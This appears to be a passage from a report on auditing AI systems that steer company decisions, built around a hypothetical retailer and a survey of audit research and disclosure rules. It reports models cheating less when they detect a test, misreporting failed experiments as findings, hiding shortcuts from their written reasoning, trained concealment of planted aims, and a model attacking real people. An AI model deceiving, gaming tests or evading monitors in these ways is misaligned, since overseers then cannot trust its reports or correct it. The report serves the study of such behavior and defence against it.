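To find a small bias in strategic advice, the auditor has to run the system on constructed cases, which can be balanced so that neither option has an overall advantage. For example, the auditor describes two stores, one in a small town and one in a city, and asks which to close, then swaps all the stores' figures and asks again. If town size should not matter, an unbiased system will choose the small-town store half the time across the two versions, whichever set of figures is better.

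However, the system may treat 780 variations on one plan all alike, in which case the auditor would learn little beyond how it handles that plan. Auditors would do better to start from many past plans, including some from other companies, and make a few versions of each.

Constructed cases can also look artificial, and some models behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick experiments, which it describes as tentative, using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about measuring agents' behavior. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task unrelated to store closures, but it is a good reason for auditors not to label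 test cases as tests.

The retailer could make its cases more realistic by altering archived requests and sending them with the planning system's usual instructions and data. It could also rerun some archived requests unaltered. If the new answers differ from the originals by more than the system's normal variation, either something about the test is affecting the results or the vendor has changed the model.

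### Models that prefer their own work

Auditors can already test whether a model favors its own output. This bias does the most harm where people do better work than the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

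A planning system biased toward its own output could score its own plan above a better one from the finance team while showing every step of the scoring. The finance team's plan might then never reach the board.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which a model misinterpreted its own experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models with a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

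The evidence that models generally prefer their own work is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The models also favored answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not have removed it.

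*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that among 20 models acting as judges, 8 favored their own output, 9 marked it down, and 3 showed almost no bias. Some apparent favoritism is poor judgment. A model that gets a math problem wrong may fail to recognize that another answer is better, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing how models treated their own answers with how they treated answers from similarly capable models. On one set of math problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the measured preference on average, but a strong preference remained on a broad multiple-choice test.

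A company therefore has to test the system it uses. The retailer could mix the planning system's plans with plans from its staff, have several outside planners rank them, and compare their ranking with the system's own. It should not use a model from the same family to judge the plans, since that model may share the preference.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the world's first law to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools.

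The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

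For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find through early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But the ratios were often unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 in 150 and their ratio about 0.53. If it advanced them instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues checked could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

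Many audits also revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. In some audits that used test data instead of data on real applicants, the auditor made up the scores with a random number generator.

For tools that score applicants, the law's test compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. The tool would pass an output audit, and only an audit of effects would find the difference.

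The city did not check the audits carefully either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

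The agency relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts many of these audits. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

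That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the agency will enforce the law more aggressively in general under its new commissioner. Complaints would be even less useful for detecting quiet steering, because a director cannot complain about a plan that never reached the board.

### Independence and access

The New York audits also show why it matters who hires the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers may have published only good results, so this does not prove the auditor was lenient. They also cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or models and reports the one that looks best.

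At the retailer, the audit committee could reduce these risks by hiring the auditor itself and letting the auditor choose the cases. It could also ask to see every test the auditor ran, including the ones that found nothing. Internal auditors could do much of the work if they report directly to the board, although they may need a statistician.

The auditor also needs the system's logs, its standing instructions, and permission to run thousands of cases on the version the company uses. A vendor may refuse unless the contract grants this access. Examining a model's internal workings requires even more access, which few customers have.

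Each audit report should name the version of the tool tested and remain available after the next report is published. In New York, some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

### How much influence is too much?

Auditors can measure an AI system's influence on decisions, but they have no agreed standard for how much is acceptable. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if an employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached for other reasons.

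This test is useful for the retailer's range managers, who approve most recommendations without reading anything else. It would also work for the stock agent, because no person decides. But it might not work for the planning system, because the directors considered many things when they chose among its three plans.

Employers also judge for themselves whether their tools meet the test. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), many say the law does not cover their tool because it does not entirely replace human decisions, although the rules set no such requirement. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage job applications, often with some automation. The missing audits do not prove that anyone broke the law, since an employer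 may have decided that its tool is not covered. But to decide that properly, the employer would have to know how much the tool influences decisions, which an audit could show.

A single limit on the influence rate would not work well for strategy. A good forecast can change many orders harmlessly, while software that changes only 4% of supplier choices is a problem if every change favors one freight network. The board would do better to list the few things it considers strategic, such as where the retailer sells and whom it depends on, and ask the auditor to report any system that moves one of them by more than a set amount in a direction the board has not approved.

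### Decision audits in the four hard cases

The blind test works best in the routine approval case, particularly if the auditor checks which way the disagreements go. Suppose managers decide on 80 ranges over a year without seeing the system's recommendations, and disagree with it on 28. Nine of those 28 are solid wood ranges, and the managers would have kept eight that the system wanted to drop. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance of managers favoring keeping at least eight of the nine would be about 2%. The auditor could also insert a few plainly wrong recommendations, such as dropping the best-selling sofa, and see who approves them, provided someone stops them before they take effect.

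In the filtered options case, an auditor who tested only how the system picked three of the eleven plans would probably find no tilt. Ten of the eleven closed small-town stores, so even a random choice of three would have left out the showroom plan 73% of the time. Most of the narrowing happened earlier, when the system drafted the plans, so a blind vote by the directors on the final three would not help either. To test the drafting, the auditor could give the system many constructed planning problems and have people who had not seen its drafts list the main options for each. If the system regularly left out the same kind of option, the board would know to ask for it.

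Withholding is a good test for the accumulated decisions case. The retailer could switch off the stock agent in 20 of its 200 stores, chosen at random. If 60 of the 200 are in small towns, about 6 of the 20 should be too. After six months, the small-town stores still using the agent would hold about 17% less stock than at the start, while the 6 without it would hold about as much as before. Because the stores were chosen at random, an auditor could make this comparison even if they thought of town size only later. The agent might cut stock further in the stores it still controls to compensate for the others, which would exaggerate the difference.

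In the concealed aim case, an auditor who does not suspect the freight network could change every field in a supplier's file, one at a time. With 40 fields and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two harmless fields would look suspicious by chance, and the auditor would have to retest them on new files. The ranking software compares suppliers often enough to provide 780 cases, and rerunning it takes few resources. But the audit would still miss the bias if the software favored the network only in circumstances the auditor did not try, or behaved differently during a test.

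## Testing a model for concealed aims

An auditor can discover by comparing decisions that the furniture retailer's supplier software favors one freight network, but only if the cases tested include some in which it does so. AI researchers have been developing a more direct test, in which they examine the model itself and try to work out what it favors without knowing what to look for.

A model has an aim in this sense if its output regularly favors an outcome its user did not choose, whether or not the model wants anything. The aim is concealed if the model's explanations leave it out.

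### Where a concealed aim could come from

One possible source of a concealed aim is training that rewards the wrong thing. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, but the score is only a stand-in for what they want. A planning system trained on managers' ratings, for example, could learn to write plans that managers enjoy reading, whether or not the plans make money.

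In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Users noticed the flattery quickly. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a deployed model that acquired a broad aim through training and kept it concealed.

A vendor or an insider could also train a preference into a model on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did this experimentally in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using three sizes of Qwen, an openly available model from Alibaba. When a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the altered models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations in which the user did not hold such views. On ordinary requests,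 the altered models behaved almost exactly like the originals, so everyday use would not have revealed the change.

Deliberate training of this kind appears to be known only from experiments. The nearest example in commercial software may be RealPage's "guardrails", which, according to the US government, tended to push up the rents RealPage recommended. The company wrote these as rules rather than training them into a model.

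The third source is a product's standing instructions, which users usually cannot see and which mostly serve harmless purposes such as setting the tone. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorization. An insider has therefore already steered a deployed system this way. People noticed because the replies were bizarre, but an instruction to add two points to certain suppliers' scores could easily go unnoticed.

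### Audits of models with planted aims

Researchers can test auditors by planting an aim in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the software that rates answers during training, which is different from being helpful, and not to admit this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it.

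According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the same work, asking the model directly never worked, but a method using sparse autoencoders did. These break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to label. If a component related to pleasing the scoring software is active when the model answers an unrelated question, the auditor has a lead.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model. AuditBench is a much larger test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, self-promotion or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained every version to resist admitting its behavior.

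The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also read conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Also use many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
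| Also make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also make the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what the model was trained on. In one test, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the model's versions.

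Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to admit it. On that type, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over plain chat.

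The investigator sometimes performed worse when it had extra information. When it could read summaries from the automated testing tool, it asked the model about a third as many questions and often pursued problems the summaries suggested. Human auditors with a vendor's test report could easily make the same mistake.

### What a customer cannot do

The most successful tools in AuditBench work without access to the model's internals, but they require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Many commercial interfaces allow only ordinary chat, which does not give customers that control. For a company that buys a model this way, 35.5% is probably a better guide than 58.0%.

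Few customers can examine a model's internal activity, search its training data or read instructions that a vendor keeps secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testing models without access to their internals was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

Training data may be the most valuable thing for an outsider to see. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of their training data, and it picked out planted examples even when these made up about 3% of the data, although less precisely than at higher shares. Their tests of the finished models, which favored a particular politician, did much worse. Auditors using scripted questions detected nothing when they did not know who the politician was, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the bias. Once they knew the politician,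 the best result for any technique on any model was 17%.

The retailer may not be able to inspect the ranking software's training data, but it can easily ask the vendor to name its owners, the companies it owns and anyone who pays it commissions. From those answers, an auditor would know to look at the freight network.

The retailer also has to ask the right company. A vendor of supplier rankings may build its product on a model from a separate developer, who can report on the model but may never have seen the vendor's instructions. Besides the logs and testing rights that any audit of its decisions needs, the retailer could ask for the following before signing the contract:

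- a fixed version of the model, with notice before either company changes it
- the standing instructions, a list of who can edit them, and a log of past edits
- a description of how the developer and the vendor screened their training data for examples that favor particular companies
- results from auditors who could examine the model's internals, including how often the same auditors found aims that someone had planted

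A vendor may have good reasons to keep its training data secret. In that case, it could let an independent specialist inspect the data and report the findings. If it refuses this too, the auditor should say so in the report.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that a piece of software has a concealed aim. It commissions an audit that finds 58% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. An audit that finds only 22% of concealed aims would hardly be worth paying for, because finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 8%.

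Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to, because an investigator tends to miss the same things every time. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, three runs would find the aim 73% of the time. But one set of AuditBench models expressed skepticism of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, and by chatting with one of these models, the investigator found the behavior in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, three runs would find it about 18% of the time. A different method would help more than a third attempt with the same one.

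AuditBench's scoring was also generous compared with a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer and could check whether it was among the ten guesses. An audit committee given ten guesses about its supplier's software would not know which one was right, or whether any was.

False alarms are also a problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary version of Llama, with no planted aim, 22 yes-or-no questions. It made false admissions on four, including that it had a hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger had a similar result when their automated auditor knew both the politician and the kind of conversation to try. The smallest model seemed loyal to the politician in 70% of audits before they altered it and in 40% afterward.

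Success rates on planted aims may also not apply to real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that tools which help find planted behavior may not help with behavior that arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be too easy to audit, because brief, narrow training can leave traces that ordinary training does not. But planting an aim can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published collections of such models and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. Some methods of reading a model's internals worked better on the less damaged models. Success rates on commercial models could therefore be higher or lower than on the benchmarks.

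### Models that recognize a test

A financial auditor does not expect invoices to change when checked, but a model may behave differently during a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the cheating task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

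The 96% does not show that the model behaved better because of the test, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic's own report on the model comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, a reviewer using tools that read the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the report gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed behavior.

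A buyer most needs the missing number, which is how much a model's behavior changes when it detects a test. The retailer could ignore an effect that changed the ranking of one supplier in a thousand. But if the model stopped favoring the freight network whenever it detected a test, no test would reveal the bias, and the buyers would keep receiving biased rankings.

Bad behavior during a test is stronger evidence than good behavior. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation, and the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommends that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when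 the model reasons that nothing is real. Likewise, an auditor who finds a bias toward the freight network should not accept the excuse that the software was only responding to an artificial case.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors should read this reasoning when they can get it, because the freight network might appear there even if it is missing from the final explanation. But they can't treat the reasoning as a complete account of why the model gave an answer.

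In a training run at Google, some of the model's solutions took shortcuts, earning a high score without properly doing the task. The training also put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

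Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The first run was small and wasn't part of any model Google sells, so these percentages don't describe Google's products.

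Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI estimated the difficulty of math problems by how long strong students would take to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take those students about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while earlier models in the test had reached problems of about 6 minutes. Picking a supplier on price and delivery record is probably much easier, so a model could do it without leaving any written reasoning to audit.

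In May 2026, AISI drew on 25 expert interviews for a report on how AI systems might become harder to check, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models also avoid some monitors more often than earlier ones did.

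### Evidence that audits and training work

Auditing methods have also improved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that shifts a model's internal activity toward honesty while the model answers. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, an investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviors with this tool and 42% to 44% without it. How such a tool is implemented matters a great deal, since an earlier one based on the same idea made investigators worse at this task.

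Another method retrains a small part of the model to bring out what it conceals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had started with 13 but excluded six that did not show their planted behavior clearly enough. Excluding them was a sensible way to test the method, but a model with a weak preference for one freight network might have been excluded too.

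*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examined a model altered to promote a fictional dessert brand, much like the retailer's problem. The researchers compared it with reference models and found internal components linked to the promotion. When they suppressed these components strongly enough, the promotion disappeared. Their task was easier than an open-ended search because they had planted the aim and knew which prompts would trigger it. Still, the result suggests that a developer who finds such an aim could sometimes remove it.

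All three methods require access to the model's internals or permission to retrain it, so a customer who only has a chat window cannot use them. They still strengthen the case for asking the developer for audit results.

There is also some evidence that developers can train models to behave better. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. Both explanations could be true, and a company could better distinguish them by hiding the signs of a test or measuring behavior in real use.

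The evidence so far does not justify assuming that most models are hiding something. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes an AISI report from December 2025, which found that models could underperform on purpose when told to but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old and covers only one kind of concealment. For an ordinary buyer, a vendor's financial interest in the result is probably a more likely source of bias than an aim that nobody intended the model to have.

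### What an auditor could certify

The concealed aim in this case is in one respect easier to detect than those in many of these experiments. The vendor earns a fee on each shipment, so the bias is profitable only if it affects many ordinary orders. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably found behaviors such as flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the model, because they appeared in ordinary answers. A preference that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. It would do little damage across thousands of sofa orders, but it could do a lot in a single decision, such as choosing a company to run a new warehouse.

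Suppose the retailer discovers the bias, the vendor says it has removed it, and the audit committee hires an auditor to confirm this. The auditor could not responsibly certify that the software has no concealed aims. But a statement like the following would be defensible:

- The auditor tested the March version through the interface the retailer's buyers use, with the same settings.
- The auditor took 300 past supplier comparisons and changed only the freight company. No ranking changed. On similar orders, the freight company probably affects fewer than 1% of rankings.
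- The vendor prepared several copies of the software and added a small preference for one supplier to some of them. The auditor identified those copies without knowing which they were.
- A specialist read the standing instructions and the log of edits. The vendor did not allow anyone to inspect the training data.
- The auditor did not test for preferences unrelated to freight. The results do not apply to later versions.

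The 1% figure is based on the fact that if 1% of rankings changed, a sample of 300 would show no changes only about 5% of the time. It applies only to orders like those in the sample. If the preference affected one order in a thousand, a random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of including none of those orders.

The copies with planted preferences are the most unusual part of the statement, and the retailer would have to negotiate for them. Without them, the committee would have to trust that the auditor is skilled. A third party could design the preferences so that the vendor doesn't choose ones that are too easy to find.

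For supplier rankings, the retailer also has a simpler option. It could use the model only to read contracts and delivery records, have staff check a sample of what the model extracted, and calculate the scores with a formula the buyers chose. The model could still make mistakes, but it would no longer decide how much each factor counts. This wouldn't work for a three-year plan, because a formula can't draw up the options.

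## Proposed reforms of disclosure and accountability

No law requires the furniture retailer to find out whether an AI system is steering its decisions. Regulators, legislators, investors and researchers have proposed or adopted measures that might help, but the strictest apply to the few companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, not to the thousands that use them.

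| Measure | What it would reveal | To whom | Who would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure guidance | Who on the board oversees AI, and AI's material effects | Investors | Listed companies |
| White House Accord | Whether a developer's safety controls work | The developer's own board | Six technology companies, voluntarily |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety plans and serious incidents | The public and state officials | Large frontier developers |
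| EU AI Act | How people oversee high-risk systems | Regulators, workers and people affected | Companies that develop or use those systems |
| Audit of agents' settings | Who chose an agent's aims and limits | The board | Companies that use agents |
| Register of delegated decisions | Which decisions AI shapes | The board and auditors | Companies that use AI |
| Named executives | Who answers for each system | The board or a regulator | Companies that use AI |
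| Protection for staff who speak up | Whether human review is real | The board or a regulator | Companies that use AI |

### What companies tell investors

Large companies increasingly report that their boards oversee AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the share of Fortune 100 companies that disclosed AI as a focus of board oversight rose from 16% in EY's 2024 report to 48% in the next one. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings. Only 28% disclosed both board oversight and an AI policy.

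Smaller companies disclose board oversight of AI much less often than large ones. ISS-Corporate reports that 22% of the S&P 500 disclosed it in 2025. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* found such disclosure at only 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%.

Niemann (2025), in *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*, describes large companies' voluntary disclosures as "more robust" than before, but they mostly describe who is responsible for overseeing AI. Wenger quotes three examples. Meta assigned AI oversight to its board's privacy and product compliance committee. Citigroup's technology committee reviews trends that "may affect the Company's strategy", including AI. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps the main responsibility and divides parts of it among three committees, one of which discussed AI in finance and accounting with senior managers. A shareholder could not learn from any of these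 passages whether an AI system had drafted a plan the board approved.

The share of S&P 500 companies naming at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026). But such experience would not help a director notice a plan that never reached the board.

In a Glass Lewis survey that Wenger cites, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports similar views among institutions that manage $55 trillion. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of US labor unions, asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on the company's use of AI in its operations and the board's role in overseeing it. The proposal failed but received more than a third of the votes.

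Voting advice has so far put little pressure on boards. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, generally opposes directors over AI only if poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. That would be hard to show at the retailer if nobody knew where the store plan came from.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the US Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. It would count planners a retailer replaced with AI, but probably not store staff who lost their jobs under a plan that AI drafted.

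### The SEC committee's recommendation

The proposal that comes closest to covering AI's role inside a company is from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record that 14 members voted for it, two voted against and two abstained.

Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a recommendation with three parts. Companies would define what they mean by AI. They would disclose how the board oversees its deployment, if it does. They would also report AI's material effects, meaning those important enough to matter to investors, on their internal operations and customers. An airline, for example, might explain how AI influences its prices. Companies would add this information to existing parts of their reports and have up to a year to prepare.

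The committee's list of internal effects includes governance as well as the workforce, financial reporting and cybersecurity. A company might therefore have to tell investors that AI drafts its board papers, unless it decided that this was not material.

The SEC has shown little interest in its Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation on AI disclosure. Its chair, Paul Atkins, urged the agency to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for each new thing that affects a business. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned the need to "force conformity" when industries use AI so differently. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) expected no new rules but called the recommendation a useful framework for companies that want to disclose more. Two months later, the SEC was looking for disclosure requirements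 to remove, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) notes that Atkins also argued existing rules already make companies report on AI if it is material. He is partly right, because the retailer has to tell investors if its sales in small towns fall far enough, whatever the cause. But a company can only report causes it knows about. In the accumulated decisions case, the retailer might honestly blame weak demand, and investors would not learn that its stock agent had been emptying the stores. The committee's version would have the same weakness, because the retailer would still have to discover the effect before disclosing it.

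### Would more disclosure help?

If every company had to describe its oversight of AI, many would copy the same few careful sentences. The committee found that companies already overstate or underreport their use of AI, partly because they don't know what counts as material. A disclosure rule might make companies' statements more consistent without making them more informative.

Companies also have secrets to protect. If the retailer published the rules its pricing system follows, a competitor could use them to predict its next discount. And small listed companies would pay lawyers and accountants for each new disclosure, even though they have fewer shareholders who might read it.

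The hardest problem is defining when AI "made" a decision. At the retailer, a person signed nearly every important decision, so the company could truthfully report that AI made none of its strategic decisions. A rule that counted only decisions without a human signature would reward the company for adding meaningless signatures.

A better rule would ask for facts that an auditor can check. The retailer might report the following:

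> In 2027 the board approved nine commitments of more than $20 million each. AI systems drafted the options for six of them. For two of those six, staff also drafted options without AI.

This disclosure would reveal no trade secrets and would not require anyone to decide who really made the decision. In the filtered options case, investors would learn from it that nobody had looked for plans beyond the system's own. It would not show that four decisions were bad, and the retailer could still avoid the threshold by splitting a large commitment into several smaller ones. It would also not cover the accumulated decisions case, where the board approved nothing.

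Figures like these are easier to compare than descriptions of committees. Henderson and Smith report that investors increasingly use AI tools to review and compare disclosures, though not yet to decide how to vote. An investor could use such a tool to quickly find the companies whose boards rely most on AI-drafted options. But if the tool's summaries left something out, the investor would have the same problem as the retailer.

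### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment that creates no new regulatory requirements. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of checks:

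1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorized hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

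The design resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added. Giving the board several separate reports sensibly reduces its dependence on management. The main weakness is enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". The accord's text allows for later laws or regulations.

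Officials from the White House's AI task force followed up in December by meeting the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Missing a deadline would embarrass a company but would not break the law.

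In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the question is fair. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies' accounts, but the accord names no equivalent for AI. The clause on external auditors, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sets no qualifications for them and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also calls for companies to "partner with" an auditor, which sounds less independent than the wording most auditors would choose.

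The accord would do little for the furniture retailer, which did not sign it and develops no models. It could help in the concealed aim case if the bias came from a frontier model, because the developer's auditors might find it. But the freight network's owner put the bias into its own ranking software, which no developer's auditor would examine.

The retailer could copy the four layers for the systems it uses, but its auditors would also need to ask whether the controls cover the changes that the board cares about. The second and third layers check whether controls are "operating as intended". The limit on the stock agent's single transfers operated as intended for eighteen months while small-town stock fell by 42%. An internal team and an outside auditor could both have confirmed that the limit was working, and the board committee would have received two reassuring reports.

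### Three state laws

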